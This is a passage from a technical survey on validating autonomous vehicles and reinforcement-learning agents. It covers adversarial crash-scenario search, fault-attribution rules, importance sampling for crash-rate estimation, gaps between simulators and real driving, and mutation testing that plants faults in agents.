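*Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) uses such a generator inside the car's own planner. Northern collisions were far more frequent than the others, so a single model for all four directions learned mostly from them and missed the rest. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses sampled failures to describe the starting states that are prone to them, which is closer to the failure region a developer wants.

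### Crashing a complete driver

The cars discussed so far had simple controllers, but the same kind of search works on complete driving systems. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri and Stocco, 2025) looks for near misses in the driving simulator CARLA and then makes small changes to those scenarios. This method found 129% more failures than a random approach and 38% more than an existing failure predictor.

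*Teach-to-Crash* (2026) also reports how many crashes the car could have avoided. A student and a teacher language model work in a loop to generate CARLA scenarios that cause collisions. With CARLA's built-in autopilot driving, the search found about 165 avoidable collisions per run, or 37 per 100 scenarios. These were about 40% of all collisions, which implies that roughly nine in ten scenarios ended in a crash. The avoidable share varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points. With TransFuser, a learned driver, the avoidable share was 84%.

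The rule behind these figures is generous. A collision counts as avoidable if, at any sampled moment shortly before it, the car had at least 5 metres of space to the side or enough space ahead to stop:

```
space needed = v² / (2 × 6.5) + 1.5 metres        v = speed in metres per second
```

At 13 metres per second (47 km/h), the car needs 14.5 metres to stop, with no allowance for reaction time. If a pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead on a road that had been clear for 40 metres, the crash may still count as avoidable, even though the car had no reason to brake earlier. The 84% therefore can't be read as the share of crashes that were TransFuser's fault, but it is still good evidence that TransFuser often crashed when it had more than enough room to stop.

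Blame can be clearer in tests that people design in advance. *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) describes merging tests in which Autoware, an open-source driving system, was stationary while another vehicle approached from more than 200 metres away. Autoware could have pulled out safely, but it waited until the other vehicle was just reaching the merging point, then drove into its side. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), Autoware passed 6 of 14 tests of basic driving skills and collided in 56% of the cases in which another vehicle turned left in front of it.

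A fault in the test setup may also cause a collision. *Text2Scenario* (2025) reports that Baidu's Apollo system had 23 collisions in 368 scenarios, but also that the software linking Apollo to CARLA sometimes lost its connection, which could cause collisions.

### Whose fault was it?

*AuthSim* (2025) points out that in many generated crashes, another vehicle rams a car that is driving normally. A search that counts every collision as a success does nothing to avoid these crashes, which are often the easiest to produce. Testers exclude them by checking whether the car could have avoided the crash, as in the tests of avoidable failures in planning, or by applying rules about who was responsible.

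| Work | Rule | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| *ReactBench-AD* (2026) | A crash is unavoidable if braking at up to 8 m/s² along the car's path can't prevent it | Crashes that the car could have prevented by steering |
| *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety with Collision Scenario Integration* (2025) | Discard a scenario if every candidate path leads to a crash | Escapes that aren't among the candidate paths |
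| *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) | The car is at fault if it hits something ahead or stationary, but not if it was standing still; if hit from behind, only when changing lanes | A car that stops for no reason in fast traffic |
| *Dynasto* (2026) | Exclude the crash if the other vehicle broke a safe-distance rule | A car that reacts badly to a rude but survivable manoeuvre |

The thresholds in such rules matter, because a car travelling at 13 metres per second needs 13 metres to stop at the braking rate in *Teach-to-Crash* but only 10.6 metres at the rate in *ReactBench-AD*. In *ReactBench-AD*, 22% of the samples in one test set and 28% in the other were unavoidable when the hazard was half a second away, though excluding them hardly changed the results.

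Rules based on the moment of contact can also assign fault in odd ways. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* always treats the car as at fault in a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist. Taken literally, this rule covers a case that Delecki and colleagues found in 2023, in which the car had stopped at the crossing and the pedestrian walked into it.

Testers can also build responsibility into the requirement, so that the search never looks for blameless crashes. Suppose the requirement is "if the other vehicle leaves at least 8 metres when it cuts in, the car must keep 2 metres away". In signal temporal logic, its robustness is

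```
robustness = maximum of  8 − (gap when the other vehicle cuts in)
                   and   (smallest later distance) − 2
```

If the other vehicle cuts in with a gap of 3 metres and the car then comes within half a metre of it, the two values are 5 and −1.5. The robustness is 5, so the run doesn't count as a failure. With a gap of 9 metres and the same near miss, the values are −1 and −1.5. The robustness is then −1, so the car has failed. The robustness can fall below zero only if the cut-in is lawful, so a search will look for the hardest situations that the rule permits.

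But people do cut in with gaps of 3 metres, so a car can satisfy this requirement and still crash often where a good driver would not. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) proposes judging these situations by the probability that a skilled and attentive human driver could not have avoided the collision. Its estimates depend strongly on the model of the human driver, so two testers with different models could reach opposite verdicts on the same crash.

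## Simulated traffic trained to cause crashes at realistic rates

To compare a self-driving car with a human driver, a tester needs to know how often the car would crash in ordinary traffic. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) report that the average American driver has only about 1.9 crashes per million miles. They trained simulated traffic to cause crashes far more often than real traffic does, then corrected the count to estimate how often the car would crash in ordinary traffic.

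### The cost of waiting for crashes

Suppose a car crashes in 1 of every 100,000 ordinary runs. If a tester simulates n runs and p is the true crash rate, the typical error of the estimate, as a fraction of p, is

```
relative standard error = √((1 − p) / (n × p))  ≈  1 / √(expected number of crashes)
```

An error of 10% therefore takes about 100 crashes, or 10 million runs.

Feng and colleagues accepted less precision. They stopped when the 90% confidence interval extended no more than 30% to either side of the estimate, which takes about 30 crashes. Their simulated car crashed in only about one in 6.3 million runs of 400 metres, so reaching even this precision would take 190 million ordinary runs.

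### Counting each crash for less than one

Importance sampling makes crashes common in the tests and gives each one less weight. Uesato and colleagues did this by choosing risky starting conditions. Feng and colleagues instead changed what the other drivers do during the run. If x is everything the other vehicles do in a run, P(x) its probability in natural traffic and q(x) its probability in the test traffic, then

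```
crash rate ≈ (1/n) × sum over runs of  I(x) × P(x) / q(x)

I(x) = 1 if the run ends in a crash, 0 if it doesn't
```

Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously in 1 of 10,000 natural runs, and half of these cut-ins cause a crash. The true crash rate is then 5 in 100,000. If the tester makes the cut-in happen in 1 of 10 runs, 1,000 runs will produce about 50 crashes. Each crash gets a weight of 0.0001/0.1 = 0.001, so the estimated crash rate is 50 × 0.001 / 1,000, or 5 in 100,000. Ordinary testing would take a million runs to produce about 50 crashes.

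A badly chosen test distribution can give a wrong answer that looks precise. Suppose drivers also brake without warning in 1 of 10,000 natural runs, and half of those runs end in a crash, but the test traffic brakes this way in only 1 of a million runs. The true crash rate is now 10 in 100,000. A set of 1,000 tests will almost certainly contain no braking crash, so the estimate stays near 5 in 100,000, and its calculated error stays small because it reflects only the crashes that happened. About once in 2,000 such sets, a braking crash occurs with a weight of 100 and raises the estimate to about 10%, a thousand times the true rate. The method is right on average only because of these rare overestimates. If the test traffic never brakes this way, the average is wrong too.

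### Changing one car at a time

A run's weight is a product of ratios, one for each decision the tester altered. If the tester alters every vehicle's behaviour ten times a second, the product has thousands of factors, and a few runs with very large weights can largely determine the estimate.

A 2021 forerunner, *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, avoids this by altering at most one vehicle at a time, and only at critical moments. The program ranks possible manoeuvres by

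```
criticality = natural probability of the manoeuvre × chance that it causes a crash
```

For example, a sharp cut-in with a natural probability of 0.0001 and a 20% chance of causing a crash scores 0.00002. A gentle lane change with a probability of 0.01 and a 0.01% chance of causing a crash scores 0.000001, a twentieth as much. A wild swerve that always causes a crash but happens once in a billion opportunities scores lower still.

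Before the tested car reacts, the program has to estimate the chance of a crash. Part I of *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* bases this estimate on a model of human drivers. If the tested car fails in a situation that people handle easily, the program may not treat that situation as critical. Traffic then behaves naturally, and the failure appears no more often than in ordinary testing.

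### Why the training signal drowns

Feng and colleagues left the choice of vehicle and manoeuvre to the criticality measure, but trained a neural network to choose the probability of the dangerous manoeuvre. The network's reward for a run is

```
reward = − I(x) × W(x) × W_b(x)

W(x)   = P(x) / q(x) for the traffic that the network proposes
W_b(x) = the same ratio for the traffic that produced the training data
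```

A run without a crash receives a reward of zero. A crash receives a penalty, which is larger the rarer such crashes are in the proposed traffic. The traffic with the highest average reward also gives the estimate of the crash rate with the lowest variance.

Reinforcement learning has difficulty here because it gives every decision in a run some credit or blame for the result. Most of the time, nothing another driver might do in the next tenth of a second would affect the chance of a crash, so the credit or blame for those decisions is noise. Crashes are so rare that this noise cancels out only with a very large amount of data, and until then it overwhelms the useful signal.

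Dense reinforcement learning discards the steps where the traffic's choice makes no difference and joins the rest. In one simulated crash, a car cut in and forced the tested car to brake, and 2.8 seconds later another car moved into its path. The program removes the 28 steps in between, which didn't matter, so the two decisions that caused the crash are next to each other in the training data.

Feng and colleagues proved that discarding these steps leaves the average training update unchanged. If the noise is similar at every step, the update's variance falls in proportion to the number of steps removed. In a trial where the traffic only had to cause crashes, the method removed 99.3% of the steps and the traffic learned to cause them, while ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress. The proof assumes that the program discards only steps that don't matter. In practice, the program's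 test was the risk of a crash within about a second, so it could discard a manoeuvre that sets up a crash much later.

The source of the training data also mattered. When the network learned from the traffic it was controlling, crashes became more frequent during training, but the finished traffic underestimated the crash rate. The network could avoid the penalty for an awkward kind of crash by no longer causing it, which is how the braking crashes disappeared in the example above. Feng and colleagues therefore collected the data from fixed traffic with a 1% chance of the dangerous manoeuvre. Awkward crashes then kept appearing in the data, and the penalty grew if the network became less likely to cause them.

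### From 190 million runs to 91,000

The trained traffic needed far fewer simulated runs to reach the same precision:

| Simulated road | Ordinary runs | Runs with trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Three-lane highway, 4 km | 9.4 million | 4,500 | 2,100 times |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
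| Busy roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |

The speed-up does not count the computation used to train the traffic, which ran on a cluster with 500 processor cores. But a tester can reuse the traffic without retraining it, and testing a second driving model this way was still about 1,000 times faster than ordinary testing.

To check the correction, Feng and colleagues simulated 234 million ordinary runs of the 400-metre highway and 3.15 million with the trained traffic. The trained traffic caused crashes in 0.32% of runs, about 20,000 times the natural rate. After weighting, the overall crash rate agreed with that of the ordinary runs, as did the breakdown into sideswipe, rear-end, angle and head-on crashes. This is good evidence for the overall rate but much weaker evidence for the separate types, because at the natural rate the ordinary runs would have contained only about 37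 crashes.

### A real car among virtual ones

Feng and colleagues then drove a real Lincoln MKZ running the open-source driving system Autoware on two test tracks in Michigan, a 4-kilometre highway loop and an imitation town called Mcity. The other vehicles existed only in a simulator, which sent their positions to the car by radio, so a crash did no damage. The estimate reached the chosen precision after about 156 tests on the highway and 117 in the town. Ordinary testing would have taken an estimated 25 million and 21 million tests, more than 100,000 times as many. The paper gives no total mileage, but 156 laps of the highway loop would be about 620 kilometres.

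There is weaker evidence for that speed-up than for the one in simulation. Nobody can drive 25 million laps to check it, and the researchers had simplified the traffic model because the full version would still have needed about 10,000 laps. The precision was also calculated from the same few tests as the estimate, so it wouldn't reveal a kind of crash that those tests had missed. The car received the other vehicles' positions directly, so the experiment tested its decisions but not its ability to detect them.

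### More crashes but no rate

Traffic is much easier to train when it can ignore natural frequencies. In the trial where the traffic only had to cause crashes, the network controlled the eight cars nearest the tested car and earned 20 points for each crash. In one run, three of them boxed the tested car in. *Weakly Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Highway Driving via Virtual Safety Cages* describes a similar tool that rewards the car in front for shrinking the gap behind it. The tool had exposed more than 11,000 collisions in learned driving systems.

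Those collisions are useful for finding weaknesses, but the number of collisions is the same whether the car would crash once in a thousand miles or once in a billion. Weighting the collisions afterwards wouldn't help much, because such traffic concentrates on the easiest crashes to cause and may hardly ever produce the ones that are common on real roads. Adaptive stress testing accounts for natural likelihood, but it looks for the most likely failure and doesn't give a crash rate either.

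Other researchers make adversarial traffic drive more like humans, but don't estimate crash rates. *Adversarial Safety-Critical Scenario Generation using Naturalistic Human Driving Priors* (2024) adds a model of human driving and reports a 44% gain in efficiency over its baseline. *Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) trains its traffic on records of human crashes. This traffic caused substantially more collisions than a baseline that crashed in 1.7% to 4.5% of runs. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) retrieves real crashes that resemble the current scene and uses them to steer the traffic. Crashes made this way should look more realistic, but they can still be very rare in real driving.

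### A thousand times the human crash rate

The Michigan group has since used importance sampling to estimate a crash rate for a newer version of Autoware. According to *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Autoware had about 3 crashes per 1,000 miles in a simulated Mcity, roughly 1,000 times the rate of an average human driver. The estimate took about 3,500 laps and 936 hours on cloud servers. A first version of the study described these tests in May 2025.

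The tests also found specific faults in Autoware. When it had the right of way in a roundabout, it didn't slow down for drivers who were clearly not going to stop. In another roundabout, it got stuck after replanning its path around a car that had edged in. Autoware's developers fixed the second fault after the group reported it.

Realistic traffic has to include human error, so each simulated driver has a small chance of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. The group adjusted the chances of different errors until the simulated crashes matched real statistics. The simulated drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. This match comes partly from the fitting, so it is weak evidence that the traffic is realistic in other ways.

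At 3 crashes per 1,000 miles, ordinary simulation would produce 100 crashes in only about 33,000 miles, so importance sampling is hardly needed. The rate also doesn't account for perception errors, because Autoware again received the true positions of other vehicles.

This result is hard to reconcile with the 2023 track tests at the same site, where the calculated 21 million ordinary tests imply only about 1.4 crashes per million. Both the software and the traffic model changed between the two studies, so we can't tell how much of the difference is due to the car.

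### Generated worlds

Recent simulators also generate the camera images, using a world model, which here means a neural network that predicts what the car's sensors would record next, given what the car does. Waymo (2026) has adapted Google DeepMind's Genie 3 to produce camera and lidar data for its cars, including data for encounters with tornadoes and elephants. Its announcement gives no figures for how closely a car's behaviour in these scenes matches its behaviour on the road. *ZYT-World* (2026) reports generating four frames per second for seven cameras on two graphics processors. *X-World 1.6* (2026) describes a test that starts from a recording made shortly before a failure, lets the car drive on in the generated scene, and checks whether it fails again.

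In *Making the World React Realistically*, Hu, Chang and colleagues (2026) also trained the other vehicles to react like real drivers. In 288 difficult scenarios, these vehicles' interactions with the tested car diverged 85% less from recorded driving than those in the best earlier world model. The comparison used the same three measurements that training had rewarded, so other aspects of their driving may have improved less. These were the time to collision when a driver starts to brake or accelerate, the peak acceleration, and the relative speed afterwards. Generated brake lights and indicators, which are missing when a simulator sends only positions, changed the tested car's driving in a quarter of the scenarios.

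A tester can use a world model to see how a car handles an elephant on the road, but would also need to know how often cars encounter elephants to turn the result into a crash rate.

### Do simulated crashes happen on a real track?

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) took two scenarios that had failed in simulation and repeated them with a real car on a track. The car behaved unsafely in 5 of 8 runs and collided with the pedestrian in one. The weaknesses found in simulation were real, but eight runs are too few to give a reliable failure rate.

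The details often differed between the simulator and the track. In one scenario that was safe in simulation, the smallest distance to the pedestrian was 5.85 metres in the simulator and 1.94 metres on the track. In another scenario, the smallest distance ranged from 3 to 14 metres across track runs, so a single track run isn't a reliable standard either.

Some simulated failures don't match real ones. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) found that altered images fool a driving network much more easily in simulation than on a physical vehicle, and that the failures in the two settings don't correlate. A simulator's physics can also be wrong at the extremes. In *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026), the simulated car reached a sideways acceleration of about 4.9 g, which no tyre can produce on asphalt. A search for extreme behaviour may be especially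 likely to find such errors, because the simulator is least reliable in extreme situations.

*DriveE2E* (2025) points out that larger comparisons on public roads are difficult because the same traffic never occurs twice. *Cam2Sim* (2026) rebuilt scenes from real footage and found that a car's simulated path was closer to its real path in these scenes than with standard graphics. These results are preliminary, with only three runs in each setting.

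### Different simulators, different verdicts

In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) ran 592 scenarios in both a simple simulator and a detailed one. The two gave the same verdict in 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for another. Nearly all of these matching verdicts were passes. Only 1.7% of scenarios ended in failure in both simulators. Of the scenarios that ended in failure in at least one simulator, only about 4% to 7% did so in both.

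This is roughly what we would expect by chance. Based on the paper's precision and recall, whose labels for the two systems seem to be swapped, simulators with unrelated failures would have agreed in about 78% and 67% of scenarios. The paper's text also describes the simple simulators as mostly missing failures, but its figures imply that they more often reported failures that the detailed ones didn't.

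Sorokin and colleagues trained a classifier to predict when the two simulators would agree, and used the detailed one only when it did not predict agreement. In the same search time, this found 2.1 times as many failures as using the detailed simulator alone, counting only those confirmed in the detailed simulator. The method still missed some failures. When they took a sample of tests that had been run only in the simple simulator and had passed, and reran them in the detailed one, 16% to 20% failed. The detailed simulator may also not match real driving.

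Even in a single simulator, the same test can pass on one run and fail on another. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) found that 1% to 5% of driving tests were flaky in this way. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists possible causes, including rounding in the physics calculations, the timing of events and delays in communication between programs.

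Flakiness is most harmful when real failures are rare. If the simulator produces a false failure in 1 of 1,000 runs and the car really fails in 1 of 100,000, about 99% of the recorded failures will be false. Rerunning each failure removes most of the false ones but may also remove real failures that happen only some of the time.

The test software can also interfere with the test. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) reports that the controller in Bench2Drive, a widely used driving benchmark, steers towards the next point on the route by itself and overrides the model being tested.

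### Combining road tests with an imperfect simulator

A tester can use a simulator without assuming that it is right. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, run the same n situations on the road and in the simulator, and another k situations in the simulator only. If F is the road result and G the simulator's, their estimate is

```
average of (F − β × G) over the n pairs  +  β × average of G over the k simulator-only runs
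```

The pairs show how far the simulator is off, and the additional simulator runs reduce the random error. With the best choice of β, the variance is that of the road tests alone multiplied by

```
1 − ρ² × k / (k + n)          ρ = correlation between road and simulator results
```

If ρ is 0.9 and simulator runs are plentiful, the factor is about 0.19, so the tester needs about a fifth as many road tests. The saving falls to 25% if ρ is 0.5. The verdicts of the two simulators in *SimFusion* imply correlations of only about 0.05 and −0.14. If road and simulator verdicts were that weakly correlated, the saving would be at most 2%.

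Luo and colleagues raise the correlation by training a model to predict the road result from the simulator result. But the model needs examples of the outcome it predicts, and a few thousand road tests of a good car may not include a single crash. The method is therefore better suited to measurements that every drive provides, such as the smallest time to collision.

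## Planting faults to grade the tests

When a search finds no failures, either the agent is good or the search is weak. A tester can find out which by running the same search on agents with known faults. If the search reveals 18 of 20 planted faults, finding none in the real agent is good evidence that the agent is sound, but it means little if the search reveals only three. This is mutation testing with altered agents as the mutants, and the mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests detect, or "kill".

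### Faults that developers really make

To make such a mutant, the tester usually plants a fault in the training code or settings and trains a new agent with it. The planted faults should resemble developers' real mistakes, because tests that catch absurd faults may still miss ordinary ones.

The 2024 tool µPRL uses this idea. Its designers searched software repositories for real reinforcement learning faults and sorted them into a taxonomy. They used the taxonomy to derive 15 mutation operators (rules for making mutants) and implemented eight of them. They report that the mutants distinguish strong test generators from weak ones.

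Tambon, Majdinasab and colleagues (2023), in *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults*, also started from published lists of faults. Their framework, RLMutation, has 11 operators, including these:

| What the operator changes | Example |
|---|---|
| What the agent receives from the environment | It gets a random reward and next state, unrelated to its action |
| The agent's training code | The code never records that an episode has ended |
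| The agent's training code | The code leaves out the discount factor |
| The agent's network | The network uses a different activation function |

The discount factor γ determines how much a later reward counts when the agent judges an action:

```
return = r₁ + γ × r₂ + γ² × r₃ + ...        r₁ = next reward, r₂ = the one after it
```

With γ = 0.99, a reward that comes 100 steps later than another counts for 37% as much. Leaving out γ is the same as setting it to 1, so all rewards count equally. The agent must then judge each push of the cart by a total that depends on hundreds of later pushes, which makes it harder to learn whether that push was good.

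The same fault can harm one agent much more than another. Tambon and colleagues trained 20 agents with this fault and 20 without it for each of three training algorithms (PPO, A2C and DQN). In CartPole, the faulty agent earned less than 90% of the reward of the fault-free agent it was paired with in 13 of 20 pairs with PPO, 7 with A2C and all 20 with DQN.

### When is a mutant dead?

A test kills a mutant of an ordinary program when the mutant gives a different answer from the original. This isn't enough for a trained agent, because training the same code twice with different random seeds already produces two different agents. The tester has to decide whether the mutant differs from the original by more than two originals would differ from each other.

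Lu, Sun and Sun (2022), whose operators Tambon and colleagues used as a starting point, compared one original with one mutant. They counted the mutant as killed if its average reward was below 80% of the original's. In LunarLander, Tambon and colleagues' 20 sound A2C agents had an average reward of 141, with a standard deviation of 56. If such rewards follow a bell curve, one sound agent will score below 80% of another about 35% of the time, so the rule would kill about a third of mutants that had no fault.

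Tambon and colleagues compared three criteria that use all 20 agents on each side:

- **Ratio:** the mutant earns less than 90% of the original's reward in at least 16 of 20 pairs.
- **Reward test:** the two groups' rewards differ with a p-value below 0.05 and an effect size of at least 0.5, and the test has a statistical power of at least 0.8.
- **Distance test:** the same statistical test, applied to distances between groups of agents. The program repeatedly draws ten agents from each side and checks whether originals differ more from mutants than from other originals.

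The effect size is Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation. Power is the chance that the test would detect an effect of that size. The numbers of mutants killed in the original, unaltered environments were:

| Task and algorithm | Mutants | Ratio | Reward test | Distance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, PPO | 12 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| CartPole, A2C | 12 | 7 | 10 | 12 |
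| LunarLander, PPO | 12 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| LunarLander, A2C | 12 | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| LunarLander, DQN | 10 | 8 | 7 | 8 |

The mutation score for CartPole with PPO ranges from 50% to 83% depending on the criterion, even though the agents, the mutants and the test are the same in every row. Testers therefore can't compare scores unless they used the same criterion.

Tambon and colleagues regard the distance test as an improvement because it kills more mutants, but a criterion can also kill more by counting chance differences as faults. All 20 sound PPO agents in CartPole earned the full 500 points, so the distance between any two groups of them is zero. Suppose 19 of the 20 mutants also earn 500 and one does badly. About half of the random draws will include the bad one, which gives an effect size of about 1.4, easily enough for a kill. But if the mutation does nothing and one of the 40 agents happens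 to turn out badly, that agent has a 50% chance of being in the mutant group.

Something like this may have happened with two of the mutants. In each, only one of the 20 pairs fell below the 90% mark, yet the distance test killed both mutants. Smaller losses in other agents may have contributed to these kills. Drawing more samples doesn't help, because they all come from the same 40 agents. A simple check would be to train another 20 sound agents with new seeds and see how often each criterion kills them, but Tambon and colleagues don't report doing this.

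The reward test is more conservative, but its results depend heavily on how consistent the training algorithm is. With 20 agents on each side, a power of 0.8 requires an effect size of about 0.9, which is stricter than the stated minimum of 0.5. If the mutants vary as much as the originals, a PPO mutant in LunarLander has to lose only about 15 of 262 points to be killed, while an A2C mutant has to lose about 50 of 141. The same set of tests can therefore get a lower score just because the agents come from a less consistent algorithm.

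A killed mutant also isn't always worse than the original. The reward test killed an A2C mutant in LunarLander whose activation function had been changed to ReLU. Only 20% of its pairs were below the 90% mark, whereas we would expect about 43% for pairs of sound agents. These figures are consistent with the mutant scoring about 50 points more than the original, so the planted fault was probably an improvement.

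All three criteria use average reward, which barely changes when failures are rare. Lin and colleagues' CartPole agent failed in 226 of 100,000 tests. If a fault made an agent fail that often, and each failure lost it half of the 500 points, its average reward would fall by only about 0.6 points. Such a mutant would nearly always survive, although most search methods are designed to find this kind of fault. To grade these methods, a tester would have to count a mutant as killed when the search finds significantly more failures in it than in sound agents.

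### Easy mutants and hard ones

A mutation score is useful only if better tests get a higher one. The designers of DeepCrime, a mutation tool for neural networks, measured this by the relative change in the score when the quality of the tests changes, which they called sensitivity:

```
sensitivity = (score of strong tests − score of weak tests) / score of strong tests
```

Tambon and colleagues made tests of different strength by changing two settings in each task's environment, such as the gravity and the power of the side engines in LunarLander. An environment very close to the original would nearly always give the same verdict, and every agent might fail in one far from it. They used binary search to find settings at which sound agents only just begin to behave differently.

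In the published counts for LunarLander with A2C, the original environment alone killed 7 of the 12 mutants (58%) by the reward test and all nine environments together killed 10 (83%), which gives a sensitivity of 0.30. Each of the nine environments killed the same six mutants, including one with the wrong loss function, so no test suite could score below 50% with these six included. Without them, the original environment kills one of six mutants and the full set kills four, and the sensitivity rises to 0.75. Part of the rise in score from one environment to nine may be luck, because nine environments give each mutant nine chances to be killed by accident.

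Mutants that survive every test are harder to interpret, because the tester is back to the original question of whether the agent is good or the search is weak. In the reward test with A2C, for example, no environment killed the LunarLander mutant whose reward signal contained random noise. The tests may have been too weak, or the agent may have learned to act well despite the noise, leaving no fault to find.

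Tambon and colleagues also combined pairs of faults to get harder mutants, leaving out any fault that every environment or no environment had killed. Suppose environments 1, 2 and 3 kill one fault and environments 2, 3 and 4 kill another. If only environment 3 kills the agent with both faults, the combination is harder to detect than either fault alone. This can happen when one fault partly hides the effects of the other.

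Six of the 12 combinations they evaluated with the reward test were harder to kill in the broader sense, meaning that fewer environments killed the combination than killed at least one of its parts. The same was true of 16 of the 23 combinations they evaluated with the distance test. But CartPole had only four test environments, so a single chance verdict could change how a combination was classified.

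### Do mutants behave like real faults?

The mutation score is meant to predict whether tests will find real faults, and there is good evidence that it does for ordinary programs. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025) cites a study of Java projects in which the score correlated with finding real faults, and another at Google in which tests written to kill mutants also found real bugs.

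They then checked this for neural networks, using 86 real faults in programs that train classifiers. They trained each faulty, corrected and mutated model five times. For every test input, they calculated a killing probability, the share of those five runs in which the corrected model classified the input correctly and the altered one didn't. Suppose the killing probabilities for three inputs are:

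| Test input | Mutant | Real fault | Smaller of the two | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Total | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 2.4 |

Coupling strength is the total of the smaller values divided by the mutant's total, here 1.2/1.6 = 0.75. It measures how much the inputs that kill the mutant also expose the real fault. Overlap is the total of the smaller values divided by the total of the larger ones, here 1.2/2.4 = 0.5. It is lower because input 3 exposes the real fault but doesn't kill the mutant.

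For mutants that alter the training, the median coupling was above 0.5 for most operators and reached about 0.6, but the median overlap was only about 0.15 to 0.25. Tests that kill a mutant therefore have a reasonable chance of exposing the real fault. However, many inputs that expose the fault don't kill the mutant, so a tester who keeps only the tests that kill mutants could throw away many useful ones.

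Even these modest figures may be too high, because Ahmed and colleagues don't subtract the overlap that retraining alone could produce. A sound model retrained with another seed would also misclassify a few inputs that the original got right, probably borderline cases that many models tend to get wrong. A mutant and a model with a real fault may both misclassify those inputs even if they have nothing else in common.

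Real faults are also hard to collect. In *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks*, Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues (2024) checked 305 bugs from five collections against their original reports. Only 47 used realistic data and matched the report in faulty code, fix and training data. After relaxing the conditions on training data for some bugs, the researchers tried to reproduce 90 and succeeded with 49. Existing mutation operators could recreate only 20% of the 305 bugs, or 43% of those left after excluding two collections that the mutation tool wasn't designed to handle.

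These studies cover supervised learning, where each test input has a correct answer and a mistake shows immediately. They are only a rough guide to agents, whose mistakes may show many steps later or not at all. A high mutation score is evidence that the tests can detect certain kinds of training mistake, but we can't convert it into a probability that the tests would find a real fault in an agent.

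### Damaging an agent without retraining it

Damaging a trained agent, for example by adding noise to its weights or switching off a few neurons, is a way to make mutants with less computation. Altering the training takes 60 to 150 times as much, according to studies that Ahmed and colleagues cite. Ahmed and Makedonski (2026), in *Quality-Driven Selective Mutation for Deep Learning*, mention a case in which making mutants by altering the training, and analysing them, took more than 123 hours for one small image classifier. Agents can take far longer to train. If an agent takes three days, training 20 copies of each of 12 mutants one after another would take about two years.

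In the study of 86 faults, mutants made by direct damage were less realistic than training mutants. This is unsurprising, since nobody introduces a bug by shuffling a finished network's weights. Training mutants had the highest median coupling for 56 faults, with ties counted in their favour. The best kinds of direct damage did about as well as the worst training operators, and removing or duplicating whole layers did worst.

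Ahmed and Makedonski try to reduce the number of mutants needed by choosing ones that are both realistic and hard to kill. Their selection cut the number by up to 55.6% while keeping typical levels of both qualities. In *DRLMutation*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) offer 107 mutation operators for reinforcement learning, covering both the training process and the trained agent. They tested the operators in five environments, including CartPole and the driving simulator CARLA. Most of the operators could harm the agent's decisions without disturbing normal training, so a developer who watches only the training curve might miss such faults.

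### A fault with no known location

Testers can use most of these mutants to grade whether a search detects a fault, but not whether it locates one. If a developer leaves out the discount factor, the fault is in one line of the training code, but it can affect the trained agent's choice in any state, and nobody knows in advance which states it will affect. If a method ranks a state with the cart near the end of the track as the most suspicious, the tester has nothing to check that ranking against.

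Tambon and colleagues come closest to locating a fault with a PPO mutant that uses ReLU in LunarLander. Four of the eight generated environments kill this mutant, all with weaker gravity than the original. The original environment and the generated ones with stronger gravity don't kill it. This result is useful because it shows which environment settings expose the failure, but it doesn't identify the moment in a landing when the agent chooses the wrong engine.

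*Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (2025) includes a benchmark for locating faults. It has 25 artificial faults of nine types, made with DeepCrime, in six models. The right answer for each fault is a place in the training code or data, such as a badly chosen setting, so a method can score perfectly without being able to find any state where an agent goes wrong.

Planting a fault in a known place is easier with language-model agents because they consist of separate parts. *AgentAssay* (2026) defines mutations that each change exactly one part: the prompt, the tools, the model or the context. *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) mutates the ordinary code that connects several agents, and its experiments show that tests can exercise most of that code and still miss many planted faults. In both cases the tester knows which part is faulty, but not at which step of a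 run the fault will first cause a wrong decision.

A benchmark for locating faults in a trained policy needs faults in known states. Morán and colleagues' planted penalty had a known location but was easy to find, because it lowered returns directly. The default actions in *Ranking Policy Decisions* also change the policy in known states, though not as hidden faults to be found. A tester could turn the same idea into a benchmark like this:

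1. Take an agent that rarely fails and choose a small region of states, such as a cart moving fast to the right with plenty of track left.
2. Replace the agent's action in that region with a bad one, and leave the rest of the policy alone.
3. Run the original and the altered agent from the same starts, with the same random draws, and keep the starts from which only the altered agent fails.
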